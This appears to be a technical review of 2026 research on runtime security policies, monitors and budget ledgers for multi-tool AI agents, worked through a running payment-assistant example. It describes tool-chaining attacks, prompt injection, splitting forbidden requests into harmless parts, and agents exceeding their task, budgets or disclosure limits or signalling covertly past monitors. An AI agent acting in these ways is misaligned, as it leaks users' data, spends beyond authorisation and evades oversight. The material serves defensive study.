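Maya's assistant uses one tool to read files and another to send mail. Her company could review each tool separately and approve both, because the file tool cannot send anything and the mail tool cannot open a file. But an agent with both tools can read Orme's confidential contract and email it to a competitor.

Combining tools can break a company's rules even when no data leaves the company. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, give the example of a database tool that handles confidential records under strict access controls and a planning tool with weaker ones. If an agent passes the database results to the planning tool, the records lose the protection the company requires.

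Labels on individual values can catch some of these cases by following the data through the agent's work. A company can also attach restrictions to the tools themselves and, before a session begins, calculate their combined effect.

### Flaws that need more than one tool

Schneider and colleagues support their case with a figure from *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026), which confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools. Of those vulnerabilities, 302 (82.7%) needed several tools. Schneider and colleagues quote the figure accurately, but it covers a different kind of flaw from the leak of Orme's contract.

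ChainFuzzer searches the tools' source code for dangerous operations, such as running a command, and works backwards to find other tools whose output could reach them. It then writes prompts that make the agent use those tools in order, and varies a malicious input until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out. In the main example, a user asks an agent for a patch to fix a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a script, saves it and runs it. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they can run a stranger's code on the user's machine.

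All 365 flaws involve malicious input that reaches a command, a piece of code, a web request, a database query or a page template. None involves an agent sending out data it had permission to read. In 225 of them, the attacker is the user who types the request, and Maya's company does not face that threat from Maya.

Testing tools one at a time would have missed most of the flaws that ChainFuzzer found, and 19 of the 20 applications it tested had at least one flaw. But ChainFuzzer was designed to find chains of tools, so its results can't show what proportion of all flaws in agents require several tools.

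### A policy with six fields

Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft propose the Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC). It requires every tool to have a six-field policy, written by the tool's developer or the company's security team. The examples below use labels from the researchers' catalogue. The catalogue lists no network zones, so the table assumes that both tools may run anywhere.

| Field | Meaning | File tool | Mail tool |
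|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Named security measures, each set to allow, restrict or deny | Access enforcement: restrict; information flow: deny | Boundary protection: deny; protection in transit: restrict |
| Classification | The most sensitive data the tool handles | Confidential | Internal |
| Transmission ban | Whether the tool's data must stay inside the company | No | No |
| Direction | Whether the tool sends data out, receives it, does both or works only internally | Internal only | Outbound |
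| Zones | The networks where the tool may run | Any | Any |
| Session limit | The longest session in which the tool may take part | 48 hours | 48 hours |

The controls come from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The four classification levels are public, internal, confidential and restricted.

### The four steps

When an agent requests a set of tools, DSCC combines their policies into one policy for the whole session, or refuses the set and reports which policies conflict.

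1. **Contradictions.** DSCC refuses policies that no session could satisfy together. For example, one tool may ban external transmission while another explicitly permits operation on the public internet.
2. **Controls.** For each control, DSCC takes the strictest setting that any tool declares, in the order allow, restrict, deny. One "deny" therefore outweighs any number of "allows".
3. **Data flow.** DSCC combines the classifications, transmission bans and zones:

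   C = max(C₀, C₁, …, Cₙ), φ = max(φ₁, …, φₙ), Z = Z₁ ∩ … ∩ Zₙ

C₀ is the level of the data the session starts with, if known, and C₁ to Cₙ are the tools' levels. φ is 1 if any tool has a transmission ban. Z contains the zones that every tool permits. DSCC refuses the set if Z is empty. It also refuses any set with an outbound tool if φ is 1 or C is confidential or higher.
4. **Denied controls.** DSCC compares the results of steps 2 and 3. It refuses the set if it has an outbound tool, C is above public, and a control on boundaries or information flow is set to "deny".

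If the set passes, the session may last as long as the shortest limit among its tools.

In clearance mode, the default, DSCC also refuses the set at step 3 if any tool's own level is below C, because that tool is not cleared for the most sensitive data in the session. In taint mode, the alternative, a public-level tool may process confidential data as long as the output stays confidential.

For the file tool and the mail tool, C is max(confidential, internal), which is confidential. The mail tool is outbound, so DSCC refuses the pair in both modes. An agent could not start a session in which it might email Orme's contract to a competitor.

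### Why another tool can only tighten the policy

Adding a number to a list can raise the maximum but never lower it. It can lower the minimum but never raise it, and adding a set to an intersection can remove members but never add any. Each rule in DSCC uses one of these operations, so if a session with n tools gains another,

Cₙ₊₁ ≥ Cₙ, φₙ₊₁ ≥ φₙ, Zₙ₊₁ ⊆ Zₙ and τₙ₊₁ ≤ τₙ

where τ is the session limit. The setting of each control can likewise only become stricter. Schneider and colleagues see a practical benefit for reviewers, who can concentrate on what a new tool adds to an approved set without auditing the whole set again.

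A drawback of this property is that adding a tool to a set that DSCC has refused cannot make the set acceptable. If Maya's company added a tool that removed confidential prices from documents, the session would still be confidential, because DSCC has no operation that lowers a level.

#### Three tools that conflict although every pair is compatible

Suppose the company restricts each tool to two of its networks.

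| Tool | Permitted zones |
|---|---|
| File tool | Office, finance |
| Register tool | Finance, data centre |
| Mail tool | Office, data centre |

The file and register tools can both run in finance, the register and mail tools in the data centre, and the file and mail tools in the office. But no network permits all three, so Z is empty and DSCC refuses the set. DSCC combines the policies of all the requested tools at once because a program that checked only pairs would have approved this set.

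According to Schneider and colleagues, only the zones can cause this kind of conflict, but step 4 as published seems able to cause it in taint mode too. That step refuses a set of tools when three conditions all hold, and each condition could come from a different tool: a public-level outbound tool, an internal-level tool, and a public-level tool with boundary protection set to "deny". It would then refuse the three tools together even though it would accept any two of them.

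### A sensitivity level that follows the data

The calculation before the session uses the levels declared for the tools. But a tool cleared for confidential files may open only public ones, or it may open a restricted file above its declared level. DSCC therefore also keeps a running record of what the agent actually reads. Each file or database record has its own classification and may have its own transmission ban. After each access, DSCC updates the session's level Cₛ and ban φₛ:

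Cₛ ← max(Cₛ, Cᵣ), φₛ ← max(φₛ, φᵣ)

where Cᵣ and φᵣ belong to the item the agent has just read. Neither value can fall again during the session.

Suppose the runtime check alone governs Maya's assistant, and the session starts at public.

| Action | Item's level | Item's ban | Session afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Orme's invoice | Internal | No | Internal, no ban |
| Open Orme's contract | Confidential | Yes | Confidential, ban |
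| Send an email | | | Refused, and the session ends |

DSCC refuses the email even if it contains only the invoice number, because the record covers the session, not the text of the message. If the assistant had never opened the contract, DSCC would have allowed the email.

Before each call, DSCC tests for a transmission ban in the session's record, on the item the agent is about to read, and in the policy calculated at the start. None of the published tests depends on the session's classification. If someone labelled Orme's contract confidential but forgot the ban, reading it would raise the session's classification without stopping a later email. To prevent this, a company would have to set the ban on every confidential file or add a test of the session's classification.

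Schneider and colleagues demonstrated the runtime part on only three scenarios. In the first, an agent read public documents and posted a summary to Slack, which DSCC allowed. In the second, an agent queried salary data that carried a ban and then tried to upload a file to the cloud, so DSCC ended the session. In the third, an agent read a restricted legal memo and immediately tried to contact an outside service, and DSCC ended that session too. The researchers used examples rather than testing every possible session because the number of sessions is almost unlimited.

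The scenarios illustrate the runtime rule but not how the two parts of DSCC work together. The initial check lets outbound tools combine only with other public-level outbound tools. With the catalogue's labels, it would therefore refuse sessions like these before they began, including the one that posted the harmless Slack summary.

### Why Alice may not get her email

Alice works in Maya's finance department, so an email to her stays inside the company. DSCC still refuses it when the mail tool is labelled "outbound", because the label applies to the tool regardless of the recipient.

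In the researchers' catalogue, the mail tool cannot share a session with any other policy in either mode. It is the only tool that combines an internal classification with outbound flow, and its boundary control is set to "deny". These are the three conditions in step 4, so DSCC, read literally, would refuse the mail tool even on its own.

Maya's company could fix this by creating a second mail tool that delivers only to company addresses and has the labels "confidential" and "internal only". If the file and register tools have the same two labels, all three tools pass in both modes, and the assistant can read the invoice and send Alice her summary.

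The payment is harder because a tool that pays through an outside bank is outbound, so it cannot join a session that contains confidential tools. Schneider and colleagues suggest dividing long workflows into smaller sessions, each with its own check. The assistant could then prepare the payment in one session and make it in another, but the second session needs the account number from the first. If the company truthfully sets C₀ to confidential, DSCC refuses the payment. Someone would have to declassify the account number so that it may go to the bank, and DSCC has no rule for declassification.

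### What the blocking rates measure

Schneider and colleagues applied the initial check to every pair and triple of the 16 policies in their catalogue, which cover 32 tools.

| Combination | Number checked | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Pairs of tools, in each order | 992 | 71.0% | 32.5% |
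| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 90.7% | 47.4% |

The rates for tools are lower because several tools share a policy, and tools with the same policy can always be combined.

Of the 95 pairs blocked in clearance mode, 91 failed because the two policies had different classifications. The catalogue has six confidential policies, five internal, three public and two restricted. If all 16 had been confidential and internal only, every pair would have passed. Schneider and colleagues accept that the rates depend on this distribution and are not a property of the algorithm.

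In taint mode, the 12 policies for internal-only tools can be combined freely with each other, and so can the three public-level outbound policies, but no policy from one group can be combined with one from the other. This allows much more work inside the company while still keeping internal data away from outbound tools.

The rates also give every combination equal weight. Few agents need both an isolated laboratory and Slack, but that pair counts as much as a file reader and a mail tool, so the figures are not an estimate of how many real tasks DSCC would block. They also do not show that checking more than pairs is useful, because the only triples that passed were those whose pairs all passed. The conflict over zones never arises in this catalogue.

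#### The reply on over-blocking

Schneider and colleagues expect DSCC to block some legitimate work. They argue that this is the better error, because a company can notice a wrongly blocked session and correct the labels but cannot undo a leak. DSCC reports which control in which tool's policy caused each refusal, so the company knows where to look for the mistake.

They also suggest that developers label their own tools, since developers know what the tools do. A central security team would set minimum levels and audit the labels, because developers benefit from permissive ones.

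The reply is persuasive for a leaked contract but less so for a payment, because paying late can also do harm that relabelling does not repair. Frequent refusals would also put pressure on staff to lower the labels, for example by marking contracts as internal, which would remove the protection. Schneider and colleagues say that running DSCC on every session would have little downside because sets of tools within one level almost always pass. But even Maya's routine task needs both internal data and an outside bank, and the researchers did not measure how many tasks agents could complete.

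### Taking account of order

DSCC's initial check gives the same answer whatever order the agent uses the tools in. But an assistant that emails Alice before opening Orme's contract cannot have put the contract in that email. Other systems keep a history of the session so that a rule can distinguish this case from one where the assistant opens the contract first.

#### SEAgent: paths between labelled tools

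*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which builds a graph of the session. The nodes are users, agents, tool calls and databases, and the arrows show information passing between them. Each tool has fixed labels for what it acts on, what it does, how serious the action is, and whether its results are trustworthy or personal.

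Each SEAgent rule specifies a path, a condition on the labels along that path, and a response (allow, deny or ask the user). One rule blocks an email if a path leads to it from a highly sensitive tool that returns personal data. If the assistant sends the email before using such a tool, that path doesn't exist yet, so SEAgent allows the email.

SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, so a forgotten rule can let a harmful call through. When SEAgent prompts the user, the user can choose to allow the pattern permanently, which creates the same risk as other approvals that outlast their task.

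SEAgent clears the graph and the agent's context after each answer. Otherwise, a web search in the morning could make SEAgent treat an unrelated request in the afternoon as an attack. If a later request needs earlier material, a separate model selects the relevant entries, and SEAgent restores their connections in the graph.

Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded in their benchmark tests and that SEAgent rarely blocked legitimate work. However, their design assumes that agents go beyond their task only when hostile text prompts them to. Qu and colleagues, and separately Cao and colleagues, found that agents often do so without such text. A path rule could still stop such an agent, but only if somebody had written one for the path it took.

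#### FORGE: what an action depends on

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write their rules in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from a database of facts. Their system, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with links to the earlier events that may have influenced each one. The following rules block an email to an outsider:

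```
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line refuses an action that sends data outside, has untrusted influences and depends on sensitive data. Under the other two, an event depends on sensitive data if it is sensitive input or if it depends on another event that depends on sensitive data. This definition refers to itself, so it covers chains of any length, such as when an agent summarises a contract and the summary is passed to a second agent and then put into an email. A similar pair of rules defines `Tainted`.

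This policy would let the assistant email Alice after reading both the contract and Orme's invoice, because Alice is not an outsider. It would also let the assistant send the contract to a competitor if nothing untrusted had influenced the session. The policy is designed to stop attackers, so the company would need a second one to stop the assistant from leaking a file on its own initiative.

FORGE can also require one step to happen before another is allowed. In a system of agents that look for side effects of drugs, an agent needed a supervisor's approval in the same session before it could query a US government database of drug labels. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it, and all 15 answers were correct in both cases. FORGE increased the average trial time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, because the agents first tried the query, were refused and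 then requested approval. Palumbo and colleagues used the same approach in a coding tool to block an agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit.

FORGE was also used to compare two policies on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. One was the Fides policy, which refuses consequential calls once untrusted text has entered the context. The other checked whether the user had requested the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. For every reported result, the agent also saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results.

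| Protection | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Shorter tool list | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with the Fides policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with request and source checks | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The two FORGE policies were about equally secure, but agents completed nearly twice as many tasks under the one that considered the user's request. *PACE* similarly found that checking authority preserves more useful work than tracing influence alone. When there was no attack, agents still completed about a quarter fewer tasks under this FORGE policy than when the request was repeated. The shorter tool list may be a better choice where a few successful attacks are tolerable.

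Somebody has to write FORGE's rules in advance or have a model translate them from ordinary language, because FORGE does not work out a policy for each new task. The researchers do not guarantee that a translation is correct. The facts may also be uncertain, for instance when a program has to guess whether a file is sensitive. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) deals with this by assigning probabilities to the starting facts in a Datalog program instead of treating each as true or false.

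#### VIGIL: the same value at each step

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with rules about a particular value. Its main example is software that helps a self-driving car recognise moving objects. One tool estimates how the camera has moved, and another uses the estimate to pick out pedestrians and vehicles. A rule requires the agent to validate the estimate before the second tool uses it. In the recorded run, the agent validated the final output but never the estimate. A monitor that checked only for a validation step somewhere in the history would have found one and missed the fault.

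Maya's company could have a similar rule that the assistant must check an account number against the register before paying into it. In the notation that VIGIL uses, this becomes

□(pay(x) ⇒ ◇⁻ checked(x))

where □ means "at every point in the run" and ◇⁻ means "at some earlier point". Because x is the same on both sides, checking Orme's old account does not permit a payment into a new one.

VIGIL turns the recorded calls into facts and fills in the rule with the values from this run. It then uses a constraint solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, to test whether the next call would break the rule. If so, VIGIL blocks the call and identifies the step responsible. If a rule requires something to happen later, VIGIL can check it only when the run ends. For example, if the assistant has to email Alice after paying Orme, the payment has already gone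 through by the time VIGIL checks for the email.

On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL caught 95.8% of the violations, but 10.4% of its alarms were false, which would noticeably interrupt routine work. Li and colleagues also applied it to 216 runs of published skills, which are packages of instructions and code for agents, and confirmed violations in 34. One of those runs exposed a fault in how NVIDIA's skills fitted together, which the company acknowledged.

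VIGIL monitors only tool calls. If the assistant runs a script that reads the contract and sends it somewhere, the history contains only the call to run the script. Zhou and Zhang note that all three systems can enforce a rule across several calls only if the monitor observes those calls. Because each system evaluates one run at a time, none of them would detect the scheduling assistant that signals an interview by its choice of slot.

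#### Choosing between them

| System | What its rules refer to | Maya's assistant emails Alice after reading Orme's contract |
|---|---|---|
| DSCC | The labels of all tools in the session and of the data read | Refused, unless the company has a separate internal mail tool |
| SEAgent | Paths between labelled tools | Refused if the file tool has the labels "personal" and "highly sensitive" |
| FORGE | Anything that may have influenced the action, and earlier approvals | Allowed by the rule above, because Alice is not an outsider |
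| VIGIL | The order of calls and the values passed between them | Depends on the rules written for the mail tool |

DSCC needs only one policy per tool and can block a dangerous set of tools before any work begins, which suits a company that wants simple protection for its most sensitive data. The history-based systems allow more legitimate work but need a complete record of the agent's actions and a rule for each pattern the company wants to prevent. A company could use DSCC for restricted files and history-based rules for everyday tasks, although none of the studies tests this arrangement.

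### Permission to read two collections but not to join them

In the cases so far, at least one item was sensitive on its own. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) considers information that becomes sensitive only when an agent combines several sources. For example, Maya's assistant could combine an invoice from Orme for £480 with a delivery note listing 40 identical items and work out a price of £12 each, which may be confidential under the contract.

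Tallam's main example is due diligence, the investigation of a company before someone buys it. An analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change the company's value. One agent divides the work into searches of the financial records, the legal annexes and a review committee's memo. A second agent retrieves the documents, and a third combines them into a summary.

The retrieval agent may read the documents in the deal room, where the parties share material about the sale, but not the committee's workspace. Permission to read each collection does not necessarily include permission to combine them. The agent might be allowed to use the financial records to check the accounts and the legal annexes to check contracts, but a summary that links a particular debt to a particular dispute might be reserved for a smaller group. Each search would then pass its own permission check, and the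 agent would still produce a document that the analyst is not allowed to see.

DSCC's maximum rule gives a combined document the strictest level of any of its sources. This works only if the combined document is no more sensitive than its most sensitive source. When an agent combines two internal collections, the rule labels the result internal, although it may need a higher level.

A history-based rule can express the restriction. In FORGE's language, it might be

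```
Deny(a) :- Deliver(a), HasFinancials(a), HasLegalAnnex(a).
```

with the last two conditions defined in the same way as `HasSecret`. The agent could then deliver a summary of either collection but not of both. Zhou and Zhang also describe Bounded Agents, which uses the session's history to reject prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the restrictions are adequate and that the system decides on one action at a time.

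Somebody still has to foresee which combinations matter, and 200 collections form 19,900 pairs, before counting larger groups. Blocking every combination would be simpler but would defeat the purpose of a summary. A rule based on possible influence may also block a harmless answer, for example if the agent read both collections but used only one.

Tallam, who works for the software company Kamiwaza AI, says a system must be able to state which combinations a person may receive and enforce this before delivering the result. She offers no general method for deciding which combinations are safe, and describes the problem as unsolved. Statistical agencies and intelligence services faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Agents make it harder because they choose their sources as they work, nobody can specify exactly how a model will combine those sources, and the person who receives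 the answer may not know what went into it.

Attackers can get a forbidden request through by splitting it into harmless parts. Tallam cites a study in which such attacks succeeded in 71% of tests across 14 business scenarios, and another in which agents identified anonymous interviewees through a series of permitted web searches.

If the system refuses to combine the sources, the analyst may be entitled to a partial summary, but Tallam argues that the system should not present it as complete if it leaves out an important document. In the example, the missing memo describes a possible liability, so a summary without it could make the company look more valuable than it is. The system must therefore tell the analyst that the summary is incomplete, even though this may reveal that a restricted document exists.

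The analyst can also request the financial summary in the morning and the legal one in the afternoon, then combine them herself. A monitor that starts each session with an empty history would approve both requests. To prevent this, the company would need to keep a record between sessions of what she has received.

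## Keeping shared limits across calls, agents and retries

The two sub-agents that each pay Orme £500 can both hold properly attenuated tokens, because the assistant's own token permits every call that theirs permit. But the two payments together still exceed Maya's limit.

Attenuation compares individual calls. If A and B are the sub-agents' tokens and P is the assistant's, then

C(A) ⊆ C(P) and C(B) ⊆ C(P)

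but Maya's limit applies to a sum, amount(A) + amount(B) ≤ £500, and neither token contains that sum. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that two agents can hold the same narrow permission when only one of them may use the last payment, and that narrowing tokens offline cannot settle which one. The signed credentials of AIP do carry a spending ceiling in dollars, which can only fall with each delegation. But the ceiling applies to each token separately, so other software has to add up what the agents spend.

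Agents that share a limit can exceed it together, however carefully each one checks. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of 10. If nothing has been spent yet, each may validly spend 6, which brings the total to 12. The remedy is either to use a ledger that checks the total when each payment goes through or to divide the budget into separate shares.

### Checking and reserving in one step

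Suppose Maya's company keeps a ledger of what remains under each grant. A simple program might check that the balance covers the payment, pay, and then subtract the amount. If both sub-agents check the balance before either payment is subtracted, both payments can pass. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, therefore distinguishes an early check, which sets nothing aside, from a reservation, which sets aside the maximum amount before the call.

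The ledger has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step:

```
reserve(grant, operation_id, amount):
    begin indivisible step
        if amount <= 0
           or amount > grant.money_left
           or grant.payments_left == 0:
            refuse and stop
        grant.money_left    -= amount
        grant.payments_left -= 1
        save (operation_id, amount, "reserved")
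    end indivisible step
    allow the payment
```

The table compares the two programs when both sub-agents, A and B, arrive at once.

| Moment | Separate check and subtraction | `reserve` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads a balance of £500 | A's request starts, and B's has to wait |
| 2 | B reads a balance of £500 | The ledger reserves £500 and the only payment for A |
| 3 | A pays £500 | B's request starts and finds £0 and no payments left |
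| 4 | B pays £500 | The ledger refuses B's request |
| Total paid | £1,000 | £500 |

The test for a positive amount matters too. *Concordat* (2026), a library for building agents, moves part of an agent's budget to a sub-agent when the agent delegates work. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so giving a sub-agent −£200 would have raised the delegating agent's balance from £500 to £700.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed reports of agents exceeding their budgets from public issue trackers. The reports concern money spent on running language models, not payments that agents made for users, but the arithmetic is the same. Eleven of them involve several agents drawing on one budget at once. When Khan reproduced this fault, the agents overspent in all 30 runs with an unprotected shared counter and in none with a properly locked one. Khan also wrote a budget library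 in Rust, a programming language that can reject a program if it copies a value or uses it again after giving it away. The library was no better than the locked counter at keeping to the limit, but it lets developers find such mistakes before the program runs.

### Dividing the limit in advance

A shared ledger works only while the agents can reach it. Zhu and Wang therefore treat a budget as credits that each have exactly one owner. When the assistant delegates the Orme payment to sub-agent A, it transfers the single payment credit to A. Sub-agent B gets no credit, so it cannot pay even if it loses contact with the other agents.

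Agents cannot spend while disconnected without some division of this kind. Suppose A and B lose contact and the system lets either of them use the last payment. A cannot tell whether B has already paid, so if A can pay when B has not, it can also pay when B has. The same is true of B, so both could use the last payment. To prevent this, the system has to assign the payment to one of them beforehand or make both wait.

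The drawback is that one agent cannot borrow another's unused share. If A stops working while holding credit, B has to wait until the system can safely recover it. When agents combine their work, the system must also count the same money only once. If A and B each pass a third agent a reference to the same £500, the third agent has £500, not £1,000.

### A payment with no reply

A correctly divided limit can still fail when a message goes missing. In Zhu and Wang's example, a grant allows two payments, and a coordinating agent gives one to each of two workers, A and B.

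1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. After a timeout, the program managing A assumes that A has failed and returns A's credit.
4. B receives the returned credit and makes another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The agents have made three payments under a grant that allowed two, although the ledger balanced at every step. The error was to treat hearing nothing from A as proof that A had not paid.

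The usual protection against paying twice is an operation identifier, often called an idempotency key. The assistant's software attaches an identifier to the Orme payment, and the bank stores the identifier with the result. If the software resends the request with the same identifier, the bank returns the stored result instead of paying again. The bank should refuse a request that reuses the identifier with a different amount or account.

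This works well for a conventional program that repeats the same request. But an agent that receives no reply may reconsider the task and make a new call, to which the software attaches a new identifier. It may hand the payment to another sub-agent, or split £480 into payments of £300 and £180 in case the amount was the problem. The bank's duplicate detection does not apply to these calls because they look like new operations.

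*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents propose an equivalent action again. The study tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, and ran each combination three times, for 10,152 runs in total. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of runs.

| What happened to the first action | Runs with an equivalent new proposal |
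|---|---|
| The confirmation got lost | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| The agent delegated the work or restarted | 24% |

The rates for the three families ranged from 36% to 44%. The researchers created the uncertainty in every run, so these figures do not measure how often agents repeat actions in ordinary use. Designers should still expect agents to repeat actions after a timeout. Single-use tokens would not have prevented the repetition, because the issuer could provide a new one for each new proposal.

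### Remembering the authorisation instead of the token

Xu and colleagues propose CapLease, which records how often the system has used a person's authorisation, whatever tokens represent it. They define an authorisation as

α = (σ, e, b)

where σ is the exact action (the user, the operation, its complete arguments and its target), e is the user's confirmation, and b is the number of times the agent may carry out the action. If Maya confirms a payment of £480 to Orme's registered account, σ contains those details and b is 1.

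A ledger allows only one record for each pair of σ and e. A request for a second token therefore leads to the existing record and creates no new permission. Each permitted use goes through three states:

1. **Issued.** The permission exists, and the agent has not used it.
2. **Prepared.** The ledger has admitted one attempt and computed a fixed operation identifier for it. The change from "issued" to "prepared" is indivisible, so only one of two simultaneous attempts can succeed.
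3. **Committed.** The payment service has returned a receipt with the same identifier.

If the reply is lost, the record stays in the "prepared" state. A retry must use the identifier the ledger computed, even if the agent has replanned or the software has restarted. Delegation takes or reserves part of the parent's permitted uses, so the assistant and its sub-agent cannot both consume the same one.

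The researchers compared CapLease with other systems on 282 scripted workflows, each containing four kinds of fault. The table shows the percentage of faults that got through.

| Protection | Unauthorised first action | Changed arguments | New token for a used authorisation | Same token used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 11.0 | 17.0 | 100 | 100 |
| SUDP | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| CapLease with a separate authority check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
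| Ledger on a server, without CapLease's tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Progent was not designed to count calls, so its 100% scores show that it needs a counter alongside it. SUDP blocks a second use of the same grant but not a new grant based on the same confirmation. The last row is the most useful for a company choosing a design because it shows that a plain ledger with the same records did as well as CapLease. The protection therefore comes from the stored state, not the token's format.

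In a further 12,000 tests, the researchers stopped and restarted the software at twelve different points. No action happened twice when the receiving service recognised repeated identifiers, but duplicates occurred with a service that did not. CapLease can limit how many attempts it admits, but it cannot detect whether a bank that ignores identifiers has acted on a request once or twice.

The ledger must also recognise when two calls would have the same effect. One might give Orme's account number with spaces and the other without. On 324 pairs of equivalent calls, rules written for each tool reduced the share that the ledger failed to match from 13.9% to 0.9%. The rules did not match any of another 324 pairs whose calls had different effects.

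An exact confirmation blocks a split payment, because neither £300 nor £180 matches the £480 Maya confirmed. Her original grant is harder to protect against splitting, since it allows any amount up to £500. CapLease counts uses, so her company would also need the running balance in `reserve`, which covers the total amount as well as the number of payments.

### Keeping the amount reserved

While the outcome of a payment is unknown, its cost has to stay out of the available balance. Zhu and Wang express this as a sum that must hold at all times:

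available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + forfeited = issued

Credit is "in transit" while it is moving from one agent to another. It is "forfeited" when the system permanently gives it up because it cannot establish what happened. The ledger would change as follows for an Orme invoice of £480.

| Event | Available | Reserved | Uncertain | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's grant begins | £500 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
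| The ledger reserves the payment | £20 | £480 | £0 | £0 |
| The software sends the request | £20 | £0 | £480 | £0 |
| Either the bank confirms the payment | £20 | £0 | £0 | £480 |
| Or the bank proves that it cannot happen | £500 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Zhu and Wang prove that agents cannot exceed the budget if the money for an uncertain payment becomes available again only on evidence from the bank. The proof assumes that every payment goes through the gateway that enforces the budget, that records survive a crash, and that the bank's evidence is reliable. They tested the protocol with small models and with two local processes that they deliberately crashed, but not with real agents or a bank.

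Even if there is no record of a payment, it may still happen, because the request may be in a queue. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) therefore requires evidence that the payment has not happened and a block that prevents the original request from taking effect later. Only then may the system release the reservation or transfer it to a single replacement request.

They tested this in Stripe's test mode, which moves no real money. In 30 trials, Stripe cancelled the original payment, rejected later attempts to confirm it, and completed one replacement. In another 30, the researchers sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same time. The cancellation took effect every time, so these trials did not test what happens when the payment goes through instead. If a provider offers no such cancellation, AID-Guard leaves the reservation in place and blocks automatic retries.

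### Disclosure as a running total

Disclosures can add up, just as spending can. Maya might let the assistant tell a supplier about a few free slots in her calendar. Each message could be acceptable on its own, but a long series would reveal most of her week. Zhu and Wang include disclosures to a particular recipient among the quantities a budget can limit.

Pandey and colleagues tested such a limit with two agents on a calendar task. Every action was permitted, but the user had consented to only a certain total amount of disclosure. They ran each agent 60 times under each of three conditions. The table shows how many runs exceeded that limit.

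| Guard | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the user's purpose | 20 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Keeps a running total | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Without a guard, Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 37% of runs (95% confidence interval 26% to 49%). The rate was 3.3 percentage points lower with the check on each action, but the interval runs from a 13.4-point increase to a 19.8-point reduction, so the experiment does not show that the check had any effect. The running total lowered the rate by another 33.3 points (interval 21.1 to 45.9).

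The researchers also ran two harmless versions of the task 60 times each. Qwen3-30B never exceeded the limit, and the running-total guard blocked none of the runs. With samples this small, it could still wrongly block up to 4.9% of runs of each version.

The guard's perfect score is unsurprising because the guard refuses any action that would take the total over the limit. Pandey and colleagues treat the score as confirmation that the program works as designed. Checking the purpose of each action left the problem largely in place, which is a more informative result. Gemma-4's results show that some models may not have the problem at all, although one synthetic task with two models is weak evidence of how common it is.

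A disclosure budget is harder to define than a financial one because someone has to decide what counts as one unit for each recipient. Sending Alice the same invoice number twice reveals nothing new, and one sentence about a planned takeover may matter more than a hundred invoice numbers. A disclosure also cannot be undone, so an email with an unknown outcome should count in full until there is proof from the mail service that it was never sent.

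### What Bounded Agents guarantees

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) combines running totals with a history of the session. It sets six ceilings when a session begins, covering delegation depth, cumulative potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across different domains, and computing cost. Software outside the model keeps the counts, and an agent cannot raise its own ceilings. In one test, an agent with a limit of two transfers attempted three, and the system blocked the excess transfer.

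The company scores each resource between 0 and 1 for potential damage. Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.78 for an email to an outsider and 0.88 for a production database. If the ceiling is 1 and the session has already used 0.78 on an email, the remaining 0.22 is enough for the calendar entry but not for the database.

Muruaga proves that this limit never becomes looser when one agent delegates to another. In symbols,

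BR(child) ⊆ BR(parent)

where BR is the set of resources that an agent may use and whose scores fit within its remaining budget. The proof requires the child to start with everything its parent has already used counted against it. But the theorem compares an agent only with the one that delegated to it. If two sub-agents each received their own copy of the remaining budget, both could satisfy the theorem and together exceed the ceiling. Preventing that requires one count for the whole session, updated in an indivisible step before each action.

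Another theorem covers prohibited combinations. The company lists pairs of actions that may not occur in the same session, such as reading confidential files and emailing outsiders. The system refuses any action that would complete a listed pair. If every prohibited outcome requires at least one of these pairs, the system can prevent all prohibited outcomes.

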